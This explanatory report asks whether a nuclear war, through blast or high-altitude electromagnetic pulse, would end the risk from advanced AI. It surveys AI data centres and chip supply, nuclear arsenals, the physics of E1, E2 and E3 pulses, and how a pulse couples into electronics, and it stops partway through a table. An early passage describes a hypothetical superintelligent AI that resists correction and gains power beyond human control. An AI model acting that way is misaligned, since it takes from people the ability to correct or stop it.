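# Nuclear War, Electromagnetic Pulses and the Long-Run Risk from AI

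## The question, and the facts about AI and nuclear arms behind it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on large data centres full of specialised computers, the power stations that supply them, and the few factories that make their chips. A nuclear war could damage all of these through blast, fire or an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a short burst of strong electric and magnetic fields that can disturb or destroy electronics far from the explosion. Some people who worry about AI suppose that a nuclear war would at least end the danger from AI. The idea appeared on internet forums about catastrophic risk well before the present boom in data centres. It also affects practical choices, such as how a foundation divides its money between preventing nuclear war and making AI safe.

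Stated that briefly, the claim runs several things together. It is true only if all of the following are true:

1. A nuclear war would expose the main computing regions to pulses or to direct strikes.
2. That exposure would disable the computers, or something they cannot run without, such as electric power.
3. The loss would last, because nobody could soon repair or replace what the war had destroyed.
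4. A lasting loss would lower the risk from AI, rather than leave it as it was or make it worse.

Each premise presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the claim is the product of each premise's probability given the earlier ones. Someone who puts each of these four probabilities at 80 percent should give the claim 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Physics and engineering bear on whether a pulse reaches a computer and breaks it. How long the loss lasts depends mostly on industry and economics, and whether a delay makes AI safer depends on what people do with the time.

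Other people have argued the reverse, that nuclear danger is a reason to hurry AI. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent a year, an illustrative figure, the chance over twenty years would be about 18 percent. If capable AI systems could help governments avoid a war, or help survivors recover from one, each year of delay would be another year without that help. The argument rests on two large assumptions, that people could control the AI and that the race to build it would not itself make war more likely.

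### What people fear from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. People who fear a loss of control reason that a system much more capable than its makers, with aims they did not intend, could resist correction and gain power too quickly for anyone to stop it. They class such a failure as a catastrophic risk, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics, because it might be impossible to reverse. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control and against human interests.

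Many informed people do not share the fear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts current opinion into three views. One is that today's AI is overhyped (the "mirage" view), another is that it resembles steam or electricity ("normal technology"), and the third is that it may lead to systems that escape human control, with potentially existential consequences ("autonomous power"). The claim about nuclear war matters mainly to people who hold the third view. If the "mirage" view is right, a war would destroy a great deal while preventing very little harm from AI.

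In this report, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed billions of people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants recovered, though it would still be intolerable.

### What a data centre contains

Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI systems, and the largest concentrations of it are in AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. It defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings, usually within about 10 km of each other, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI.

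The essential component of an AI data centre is the accelerator, a chip that performs many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common, though Google and Amazon design their own. Each accelerator needs fast memory chips beside it, or it would sit idle waiting for data. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, with a footprint of about half a square metre, and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts.

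That much power in so little space quickly overheats the chips, and fans cannot carry the heat away. A liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. Chillers then release the heat outdoors, in some designs by evaporating water in a tower. Rows of chillers show up on satellite images, so nobody can hide one of these sites.

AI data centres get their electricity from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, was designed to start on its own gas plant and connect to the grid as it grew. Diesel generators provide backup power, and the plans for one data centre that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of them. But diesel is only a short-term backup. Epoch AI notes that at gigawatt scale, running the generators for a few hours could produce enough emissions to require a major permit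 under US law. A government would presumably waive such a rule after a nuclear attack, but the generators would still need a supply of fuel.

An attack or an accident of war can therefore stop the same site in several ways, and "disabled" can mean very different losses. A site that has only lost power can restart when power returns. Ruined pumps have to be replaced first, and if the accelerators are ruined, the operator has to wait in line for new ones.

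### Where the computers and the factories are

By the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where SpaceXAI had 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power capacity for its computers. Epoch AI estimates that the site has as much computing power as about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, was second at 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The same source says that its estimate for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin of about 2,263 MW for 2028.

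The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of capacity for computers, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 GW. The five largest sites have 4.4 GW of the capacity for computers, about 28 percent. In September 2026, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44 percent of global AI compute. If compute is roughly proportional to power, the five largest sites hold something like an eighth of the world's AI compute. Losing them would severely hurt their owners but leave most of the world's accelerators intact.

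AI computing power is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent, by Epoch AI's count, so a war that reached both could affect about nine-tenths of it. Within the United States, the large sites are more often in the Midwest and the South, where power is easier to get, and Texas alone has 15 of the 99. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their boards would decide much of what to rebuild.

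Chip-making is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, which ties the whole industry to Taiwan. Two of the three main makers of memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, have chip factories (fabs) in South Korea. China's industry could not currently replace this production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

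Data centres have already been attacked in war, though not yet the ones that matter most to AI. In the spring of 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian forces attacked Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf states and interrupted Amazon's service. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. Even so, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) concluded that the war would probably not derail the growth of compute worldwide unless it escalated dramatically, partly because the Gulf holds a small share of the world's compute.

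### Arsenals and arms control in late 2026

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Governments keep the exact numbers secret, so the standard figures are estimates. Those below are for early 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count at the Federation of American Scientists. The military stockpile consists of warheads that armed forces could use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

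| Country | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the same totals, but Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the counting for both organizations, so the match is not independent confirmation. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) adds that about 4,012 warheads are deployed with missiles and aircraft, and that 2,100 to 2,200 of those, nearly all Russian or American, are on high alert.

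The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,300 in 1986 and is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The usable stockpile is growing. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it is about 130 warheads larger than a year earlier, though part of the increase reflects a new assessment of Russian forces. China's stockpile is growing fastest, but even with 1,000 warheads in 2030 it would be about a quarter the size of the present Russian or American stockpile.

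No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals since February 2026, when New START, the last agreement to cap US and Russian strategic forces, expired. President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial sharply critical of Trump. In May 2026, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

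Then, on 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. Washington and Moscow still notify each other of certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock, but Beijing has barely any such arrangements with Washington, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

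### Three kinds of nuclear war

"Nuclear war" covers events so unlike one another that no single answer about AI could fit them all. Three scenarios mark out the range.

In the smallest case, an attacker sets off a few nuclear weapons high above one or more computing regions, and no city burns. The harm comes from high-altitude EMP (HEMP), the pulse produced by a nuclear explosion above roughly 30 km. The pulse reaches the ground over a very wide area. Fabs and data centres stay standing, and the damage depends on how the pulse affects electronics and the grid.

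A regional war involves tens or a few hundred warheads, most of them exploding in the countries that fight it. One example would be a war between India and Pakistan, which have about 360 warheads between them. According to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles in May 2025, although both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Neither country has much of the world's AI compute, so a nuclear war between them would damage computing indirectly, through disrupted trade and possibly nuclear winter, a global cooling that occurs when soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere. A nuclear war in Korea would also be regional, but it would put a large part of the world's memory-chip production within reach of the fighting.

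In a large exchange between great powers, such as the United States and Russia or the United States and China, each side fires hundreds or thousands of warheads at the other. The countries that have most of the world's compute then suffer direct strikes, electromagnetic pulses, fires and soot together, and the casualties include people who might have made repairs. One scenario can also lead to another, since a high-altitude burst could begin a large exchange.

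### Delay, halt and permanent end

People who say that a war would "stop" AI may mean a delay, a halt for a generation, or a permanent end. A delay lasts from months to perhaps fifteen years, after which the same companies and governments, or close successors, resume work with much the same knowledge. A halt for a generation lasts roughly 25 years or more, long enough that skilled engineers retire or die and the supply chain has to be rebuilt. A permanent end means that nobody ever develops advanced AI again.

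A rough calculation shows the difference between a delay and a halt. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If a war left a fraction *f* of it and growth then resumed at the old pace, compute would regain its pre-war level after ln(1/*f*) / ln(3.3) years. Recovery would take seven months after a loss of half, a little under two years after a loss of 90 percent, and a little under four years after a loss of 99 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because the old pace depended on working fabs, ample electric power and enormous investment, and a war might end all of that. But they show that destroying even nearly all existing computers would cause only a delay if the means of making more survived, so a halt would require the loss of the industry.

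A permanent end to AI development requires far more. Over centuries, every later society would have to be unable or unwilling to rebuild AI, even with the help of books, surviving machines and the knowledge that it once worked. A lasting worldwide ban could in principle achieve this without widespread destruction. If the war achieved it by permanently destroying humanity's capacity to rebuild, that loss would itself meet the definition of an existential catastrophe.

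## How a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse

Most of the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion forms outside the weapon. The weapon emits radiation and hot debris, and the upper atmosphere, the Earth's magnetic field and conductive rock underground convert a little of that energy into electric fields (Humphreys, 2022, *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats*).

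In a statement to the US energy regulator, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) distinguished the three parts of a HEMP by cause as well as duration. E1 lasts less than a microsecond and comes from gamma rays that reach the atmosphere directly from the explosion. E2 is weaker, lasts around a millisecond and comes from gamma rays produced slightly later. E3 lasts from seconds to minutes and comes from hot, electrically conducting gas moving through the Earth's magnetic field. A single explosion produces all three, one after another. They threaten different equipment, so a claim about "EMP" is hard to check without knowing which part it refers to.

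### From gamma rays to a radio pulse

Gamma rays consist of photons, as light and radio waves do, but each photon carries far more energy. When a nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere, gamma rays typically carry only 0.1 percent of the energy, according to *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory by Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010). About 70 percent of the energy leaves as X-rays and 25 percent as the motion of debris.

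Even that small share produces a vast number of gamma rays. *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (Gombosi, Baker and colleagues, 2016) goes through a calculation by Conrad Longmire, the Los Alamos physicist who explained E1 in the 1960s. A 1-megaton explosion releases 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules. If 0.3 percent of that goes into gamma rays with an average energy of 2 million electronvolts (MeV), the explosion emits about 4 × 10²⁵ of them. They form a thin shell that expands in every direction at the speed of light.

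The shell changes very little until it meets air. A 2 MeV gamma ray typically passes through about 220 kg of air per square metre before it hits anything, and one coming down from space has passed through that much by an altitude of about 30 km. Most collisions therefore happen in a layer around that height, which Savage and colleagues place at roughly 20 to 40 km. In these collisions, known as Compton scattering, the gamma ray knocks an electron out of an air molecule and gives it, on average, about half of the gamma ray's energy. The gamma ray then continues in a new direction, while the electron moves mostly forwards, away from the explosion, at about 94 percent of the speed of light.

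Next the Earth's magnetic field bends the electron's path. In the field that Longmire assumed (5.6 × 10⁻⁵ tesla), a 1 MeV electron would travel in a circle with a radius of 85 m and a circumference of about 530 m. Collisions with air stop it after about 170 m, so it completes only a third of a turn. The electron radiates as it turns, as any electric charge does when it changes direction. The physicist Hans Bethe's 1957 estimate of the high-altitude pulse left out this turn and was far too low.

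In *Radiative Reactions and Coherence Modeling in the High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, Vittitoe and Rabinowitz calculate that a single Compton electron produces a peak field of only about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ volts per metre at a distance of 35 km. Producing 50,000 volts per metre would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ electrons radiating in step, which physicists call coherence. The electrons can do this because the shell of gamma rays releases them in the right order and the same magnetic field bends their paths the same way.

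It remains to explain why the pulse is so short. An electron takes about 600 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to stop, yet the pulse at the ground peaks within a few nanoseconds. The explanation is that the electron almost keeps up with its own radiation, so waves that it emits at different points along its path arrive nearly together. Let *t* be the time since the electron left its molecule, and let *T* be the time at which someone directly below receives the radiation, counted from the earliest possible arrival. Longmire's relation is

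*T* = *t* − (*r*/*c*) sin(*ωt*)

where *r* is the 85 m radius, *c* is the speed of light and *ω* is the rate at which the electron turns. At first *T* is only about 0.06 *t*. With these numbers, the radiation from the first 105 nanoseconds of the electron's flight arrives within about 8 nanoseconds. After that the field from this electron changes sign and becomes small.

### The Karzas-Latter model and the limit on the peak

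William Karzas and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation worked out the same theory independently of Longmire and published a usable approximation in 1965. Specialists have since written many computer codes but kept most of them private. Hartnett (2024), in *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, released what he believes is the only public one. His code also uses a shortcut that L. W. Seiler introduced in 1975 to avoid some slow integrals.

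The model follows a straight line from the explosion to a point on the ground. For each component of the field across that line, it solves

(2/*c*)(1/*r*) ∂(*rE*)/∂*r* = −*μ*₀*J* − *μ*₀*σE*

Here *r* is now the distance from the explosion, *E* is the electric field, *J* is the current of Compton electrons across the line, *σ* is the electrical conductivity of the air and *μ*₀ is a constant. The first term on the right strengthens the field and the second weakens it. Hartnett assumes that both act only between 20 and 50 km altitude. Below that band the pulse travels freely, and its field falls in inverse proportion to distance.

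As a Compton electron travels through the air, it knocks loose tens of thousands of slower electrons. These move in random directions, so they produce no net current on their own, but they make the air conductive, which weakens the electric field.

This is why the peak saturates, or stops rising much as the explosion gets larger. The field stops growing when the two terms on the right cancel, which happens at *E* = −*J*/*σ*. Doubling the output of gamma rays doubles the current, but it also doubles the number of slow electrons and hence the conductivity, so the ratio stays nearly the same. It changes slightly, partly because conductivity accumulates during the pulse and a stronger burst reaches its limit a little earlier. Hartnett ran the model for yields from 1 kiloton to 100 megatons and found that increases beyond a few hundred kilotons had very little effect on the peak.

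A rough calculation shows how strong the limit is. If air did not conduct, Longmire's simplest formula would give a field of more than 5 million volts per metre for a 1-megaton burst at 100 km, about a hundred times the value that engineers use as a worst case. (Gombosi and colleagues print a figure of 2 × 10⁵ for this burst, but the number of gamma rays per square metre behind it fits an explosion about 370 km from the absorbing layer, not 70 km.)

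Another reason yield is a poor guide to E1 is that, as Savage and colleagues point out, weapons of equal yield can differ in their output of gamma rays and high-energy X-rays, the only outputs used to calculate E1. The X-rays mostly make the air conductive, which lowers E1's peak.

### How far to trust the models

Hartnett expects his code's results to be right only to within a factor of about ten, and warns against using it where accuracy matters. The code assumes that every Compton electron has the same energy and direction, and travels at constant speed until it stops abruptly. It also leaves out the X-rays, which probably makes the calculated fields too high. Seiler's shortcut is inaccurate from a few tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, but the peak comes earlier, at 15 nanoseconds in Hartnett's example.

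Among more elaborate codes, the usual standard of comparison is CHAP, which Longmire helped develop in the early 1970s. Hartnett reports that a later Chinese code agrees well with CHAP, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the two codes could share a mistake.

Vittitoe and Rabinowitz thought that models of the pulse might overstate its peak by omitting a backward force on the electrons that produce it. A wave with a peak of 50,000 volts per metre carries momentum, which has to come from those electrons. Dividing the momentum among roughly 10¹³ electrons per square metre, they found an average backward force of about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons on each. The magnetic force that bends the electrons' paths is at most about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ newtons, so the backward force is not negligible. If the models omitted it, governments would be spending money on protection against a field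 that cannot occur. Hartnett's code does omit one closely related effect, the magnetic field that the turning electrons create.

Measurements limit how large such an error could be. According to Gombosi and colleagues, three American high-altitude tests in 1962, including Starfish Prime, produced early fields of tens of thousands of volts per metre that peaked at around 10 nanoseconds. Savage and colleagues reproduce a 1977 comparison in which the calculated pulse closely matches a recorded one, once the calculation allows for distortion by the instruments and the aircraft carrying them. This is good support for the theory, but the data are limited. Some of the 1962 recordings went off the scale, the instruments covered a limited range of frequencies, and the nuclear powers moved their tests underground before anyone had a full theory to check. The measurements confirm the mechanism and the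 order of magnitude, but a factor-of-two error in the worst case would be harder to rule out.

### The standard E1 waveform

Engineers who test equipment need one agreed pulse. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards, published the most widely used one in 1996. It is the difference of two exponentials:

*E*(*t*) = 1.3 × 50,000 × (e^(−4×10⁷ *t*) − e^(−6×10⁸ *t*)) volts per metre

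with *t* in seconds from the start of the pulse. The exponential with the larger constant dies away quickly and sets the rise, and the other sets the slower fall. The factor of 1.3 makes the peak exactly 50,000 volts per metre. Savage and colleagues list the main properties:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak field | 50,000 volts per metre |
| Time of peak | 4.8 nanoseconds |
| Rise from 10 to 90 percent of peak | 2.5 nanoseconds |
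| Width at half of peak | 23 nanoseconds |
| Peak power | 6.6 million watts per square metre |
| Total energy | 0.115 joules per square metre |

The E1 pulse carries little energy, but delivers it so quickly that its power is enormous. Savage and colleagues estimate that a person standing a mile from a 10-kilowatt FM radio station receives as much energy per square metre about every three minutes as the standard pulse delivers in total, though the pulse's peak field is 73,500 times stronger than the station's. They also calculated the total E1 energy over the whole area exposed by a 500-kiloton burst at 75 km. It came to about 1,460 kilowatt-hours, which is between two and three millionths of the explosion's energy and would run an average American home for 53 days.

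The waveform combines the high peak and fast rise found near the centre of the exposed area with a level meant to cover the worst likely case, and a real explosion need not produce exactly this pulse at any location. An earlier standard shape, from Bell Laboratories in 1975, had the same peak but took about 10 nanoseconds to rise and more than 100 to fall by half. Das, Guttromson and Catanach (2024), in *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis*, list the unknown shape of a future pulse as one reason laboratory tests cannot establish how equipment would fare.

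### Why the field varies from place to place

A magnetic field bends an electron's path most when the electron crosses the field lines at right angles, and not at all when it travels along them. Compton electrons mostly travel outward from the explosion, so the angle at which they cross the field lines depends on their direction. As a result, some places on the ground receive a strong pulse and others hardly any.

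Above the central United States, the Earth's magnetic field lines slope down towards the north at about 68 degrees from the horizontal. For a burst at 100 km, the line from the explosion parallel to the field reaches the ground about 40 km north of ground zero, the point directly below the burst, and E1 almost vanishes there. A line at right angles to the field reaches the ground about 250 km south of ground zero. The pulse is usually strongest somewhat closer in than that, because radiation on a steeper path crosses the atmosphere more directly. A map of peak fields therefore has a curved band of high values south of ground zero and a weak spot just to the north, and engineers call it a "smile diagram". Hartnett reproduced this pattern for a burst over Kansas. His map for a burst over Sydney, south of the magnetic equator, shows the pattern flipped, with the curved band north of ground zero.

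The pattern changes with magnetic latitude, which is measured from the magnetic equator. Near the magnetic equator the field lines are almost horizontal, so a line straight down from the explosion crosses them at nearly right angles, and ground zero gets a strong pulse. Near a magnetic pole the lines are almost vertical, and the weak spot moves to ground zero.

The pulse's peak also depends on the strength of the Earth's magnetic field, which roughly doubles between the magnetic equator and the poles. In Hartnett's equations, the strongest part of the Compton current is at first proportional to the magnetic field strength, and the conductivity does not depend on it, so the limit *J*/*σ* is higher at high latitudes. The American tests of 1962 took place over the Pacific at a magnetic latitude of only about 10 degrees. Other things being equal, the same explosions over North America or northern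 Europe would probably have produced stronger peaks.

### The footprint, and the field inside it

E1 travels in straight lines, so it reaches only those places from which the explosion is above the horizon. For a spherical Earth of radius *R* (6,371 km) and a burst at height *h*, the distance along the ground from ground zero to the edge of the exposed area is

*d* = *R* arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*))

with the angle in radians. For a burst at 100 km, *R*/(*R* + *h*) is 0.9845, the angle is 0.176 radians and *d* is about 1,120 km.

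| Burst height | Distance to the edge | Exposed area |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | about 620 km | 1.2 million km² |
| 100 km | about 1,120 km | 3.9 million km² |
| 400 km | about 2,200 km | 15 million km² |

The exposed area grows almost in proportion to the height of the burst. Maps of these circles are common and easy to misread, because a place well inside the circle can receive a small fraction of the peak field. For a burst at 75 km over the central United States, Savage and colleagues calculated that the peak field, averaged over the exposed area, was 10.4 percent of the peak at the strongest point. If the strongest point had the standard 50,000 volts per metre, the average would be about 5,200.

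The pulse is weaker towards the edge of the exposed circle for several reasons. The intensity of the gamma rays falls with the square of the distance they travel before reaching the atmosphere. They then cross the atmosphere at a shallow angle, which lowers the pulse's peak, makes it last longer and removes much of its high-frequency content. The pulse also weakens as it travels to the ground, and for a burst at 100 km, the edge of the circle is more than eleven times as far from the explosion as ground zero is. Above about 100 km, raising the burst exposes more ground but lowers the maximum field.

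The field near the ground also differs from the one on the map, which shows only the incoming wave and not the part the ground reflects. Close to the surface, the reflection tends to cancel the horizontal part of the field and strengthen the vertical part, by amounts that depend on the soil and its moisture. Buildings, fences and power lines change the field further. So even if someone knew the height and position of a burst, they could not work out the field at a data centre from its distance to ground zero alone.

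Everything inside the circle receives the pulse at nearly the same moment. From a burst at 100 km, the pulse takes a third of a millisecond to reach ground zero and 3.8 milliseconds to reach the edge. Both times are well under one cycle of the mains supply.

### E2, the intermediate part

E2 comes from the same basic process as E1, but its gamma rays arrive later. Some have scattered in the air and taken a longer route. Others are produced when neutrons from the explosion strike air molecules. Because these gamma rays arrive over a much longer time, they drive a weaker current. Gombosi and colleagues put E2's peak several hundred times lower than E1's. That would be around 100 volts per metre where E1 reaches its standard peak. Most of E2 is over within about 10 milliseconds, although a weak tail lasts for up to a second.

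E2 resembles lightning in its timing. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that analysts generally ignore E2 because power systems are already protected against lightning. But Gombosi and colleagues note that E2 follows E1 almost immediately, so if E1 has disabled the surge protection, E2 may damage equipment that would otherwise have been protected.

### E3, the slow part

E3 begins with the X-rays and debris, which carry nearly all the explosion's energy, and does not depend on Compton electrons. It has two causes, which act one after the other.

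The earlier phase, called E3A or the blast wave, lasts from about 1 to 10 seconds. The weapon's debris is so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, which makes it an excellent conductor. The debris expands at more than 1,000 km per second at first. Because a good conductor resists changes in the magnetic field inside it, the expanding cloud pushes the Earth's field aside and forms a magnetic bubble. The bubble slows mainly because of air pressure below about 300 km and mainly because of the Earth's magnetic field at greater heights.

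Meanwhile, X-rays from the explosion heat and ionise a layer of air at an altitude of 80 to 110 km. This layer conducts electricity and partly shields the ground beneath it from the disturbance above. Farther away, the distorted magnetic field induces weak electric fields in the ground over a very wide area.

The later phase, called E3B or the heave, lasts from about 10 seconds to 5 minutes and matters mainly for bursts above about 150 km. Debris and hot ions stream down along the magnetic field lines and deposit their energy at around 130 km, in the ionosphere, the region of the upper atmosphere that contains many free electrons and ions. Ultraviolet light from the explosion heats the same region. The heated air expands and then rises. Because this air conducts electricity, its movement across the magnetic field generates a current, as in a dynamo. The current flows westward through the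 hottest part and returns to the north and south of it, inducing an opposite pattern of currents in the ground below. The heated patch is only several hundred kilometres across, so the heave affects a much smaller area than the blast wave.

The ground affects E3 more than it affects E1, because slow changes penetrate deeper. A wave of frequency *f* reaches a depth of roughly 1/√(π*fμ*₀*σ*) in ground of conductivity *σ*. At a conductivity of 0.001 siemens per metre, which is fairly ordinary for soil, that depth is about 5 m at 10 million cycles per second, within the range of E1, and about 160 km at one cycle every 100 seconds, which is typical of E3. Predicting E3 at a particular place therefore requires knowing about the rock deep beneath it.

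E3 has a weak electric field but can produce a large voltage along a power line. *Comparing the Impact of HEMP Electric Field Waveforms on a Synthetic Grid* (Lee and Overbye, 2018) reports that studies of power grids had used two E3 waveforms, with peaks of 24 and 40 volts per kilometre. Even the larger is about a millionth of the standard E1 peak. But the E3 field points in much the same direction for many seconds, and a transmission line can be hundreds of kilometres long. A field of 40 volts per kilometre along a 100 km line adds up to 4,000 volts. A laptop on battery power has no such length of wire, so E3 alone would not affect it.

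### Ground bursts, solar storms and other pulses

People often discuss HEMP together with other electromagnetic disturbances, and evidence about one can be misleading about another.

A nuclear explosion on or near the ground produces a source-region EMP. The gamma rays immediately hit dense air, so the strong fields stay close to the explosion, where blast and heat would usually destroy ordinary equipment anyway. The pulse matters most for military systems built to survive the blast, such as buried ones. It can do harm farther away only through long conductors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Effects of Electromagnetic Pulses on Communication Infrastructure* (2024) notes that such a pulse can cause large surges in power lines. An explosion in the lower atmosphere but well above the ground produces only small fields, according to Savage and colleagues. A war in which every warhead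 exploded at low altitude over its target would cause immense destruction without the continent-wide E1 that people associate with nuclear war.

Solar storms resemble only the E3 part of a HEMP. Eruptions on the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the slow changes induce currents in the ground and in long power lines. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents US power companies, compares E3 to a severe solar storm. But a solar storm sends no sudden shell of gamma rays into the atmosphere, so it produces no E1. Computers have come through many solar storms unharmed, but this is no evidence that they would survive a HEMP. Damage to a grid in a solar storm also doesn't show what E1 would do to the computers connected to it.

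Non-nuclear devices, sometimes called e-bombs, use electrical equipment to produce intense radio waves or microwaves. They can disturb or damage electronics, and Savage and colleagues take seriously the possibility that criminals or terrorists might use them against a building or a substation. Much of their output is at higher frequencies than E1, and they work at short range. The table compares the different pulses.

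| Disturbance | Cause | Where it is strong | Nearest part of a HEMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Compton electrons turning in the magnetic field | Parts of a region up to thousands of km across | – |
| E2 | Late gamma rays | Roughly the same region | – |
| E3 | Debris pushing the magnetic field aside; rising ionosphere | Wide area for the blast wave; hundreds of km for the heave | – |
| Ground-burst pulse | Gamma rays in dense air and soil | Near the explosion, and along attached lines | None closely |
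| Solar storm | Disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by the Sun | Very wide areas | E3 |
| Lightning | Discharge between cloud and ground | Near the strike | E2 |
| Non-nuclear device | Radio or microwave generator | Near the device | E1, at higher frequencies |

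## What the pulse does to computers and other electronics

Many accounts of nuclear war state that a pulse would destroy most electronic devices. Arturo Macías said this in an online discussion about nuclear war and AI, as one of several reasons to expect a war to bring society down. Another commenter objected that Macías had supported none of these reasons, and that according to Wikipedia most vehicles and mobile phones would continue to work. Macías replied with a link to a fact sheet from Washington State's health department and a passage about computers, telecommunications equipment and cars. The passage describes much of this equipment as "potentially vulnerable", a weaker claim than the one he was defending. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similarly broad statement, that a pulse could short-circuit essentially any device containing semiconductors, but it cites the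 same fact sheet, so it is not independent support for Macías's claim.

Specialists' predictions have ranged from severe destruction to no damage at all, according to Vittitoe's 1989 report, *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight incident?* Savage and colleagues doubt both extremes. They think it unlikely that all electronics would stop working even in a small region, but they expect the pulse to strongly affect unprotected equipment on long cables and break some of it. In its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008), written for the US Congress, the EMP Commission warns of widespread and long-lasting damage to infrastructure. That could happen even if most devices survived, because a power station or a pipeline can depend on a few control units.

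### How a field becomes a voltage

An electric field pushes the charges in a conductor along it, and a changing magnetic field drives a current around any closed loop of conductor. Coupling is the name for both processes. For a conductor much shorter than the pulse, the electric part is simple to estimate:

*V* ≈ *E* × *L* × cos *θ*

where *E* is the field, *L* is the length of the conductor and *θ* is the angle between them. At the standard E1 peak of 50,000 volts per metre, a wire 1 cm long and parallel to the field picks up about 500 volts, and a 10 cm wire about 5,000. Most digital circuits run on a few volts or less. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, says that 500 volts could be enough to permanently damage small components.

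The figure of 500 volts is close to a worst case because it applies to an isolated wire. The voltage drops once the wire is connected to a circuit, since such a short wire can supply very little charge. Most conductors in a computer are also not isolated. On a typical circuit board, a copper track runs a fraction of a millimetre above a continuous layer of metal, and a chip is affected by the voltage between the two. If the gap is 0.2 mm and the field points straight across it, multiplying field by gap gives 10 volts, a fiftieth of the figure for the isolated wire. This might still well disturb a chip that runs on about 1 volt.

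The pulse's changing magnetic field induces a voltage in a loop of conductor, in proportion to the loop's area. The standard pulse has a peak magnetic field of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ tesla (its electric field divided by the speed of light), and most of the rise takes 2.5 nanoseconds, so the field changes at roughly 50,000 tesla per second. That induces about 5 volts in a loop of 1 square centimetre and about 500 volts in a loop 10 cm by 10 cm. A cable between two metal boxes that touch the same frame forms a loop with the boxes and the frame.

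The main part of the pulse is only about 7 m long as it travels through the air, so it reaches different parts of a longer cable at different times. The voltages it produces in those parts may or may not add together, depending on the pulse's direction. They add best when the pulse travels nearly along the cable, but a pulse travelling exactly along it produces almost no voltage because its electric field is at right angles to the cable. Savage and colleagues calculated the voltage on several kinds of line, each placed at random within the exposed area, with the horizontal lines also pointing in random directions. The table gives the voltage that half of the lines of each kind would exceed.

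| Conductor | Burst at 170 km | Lower burst |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead power line, 100 m | 2,000 V | 6,000 V (50 km) |
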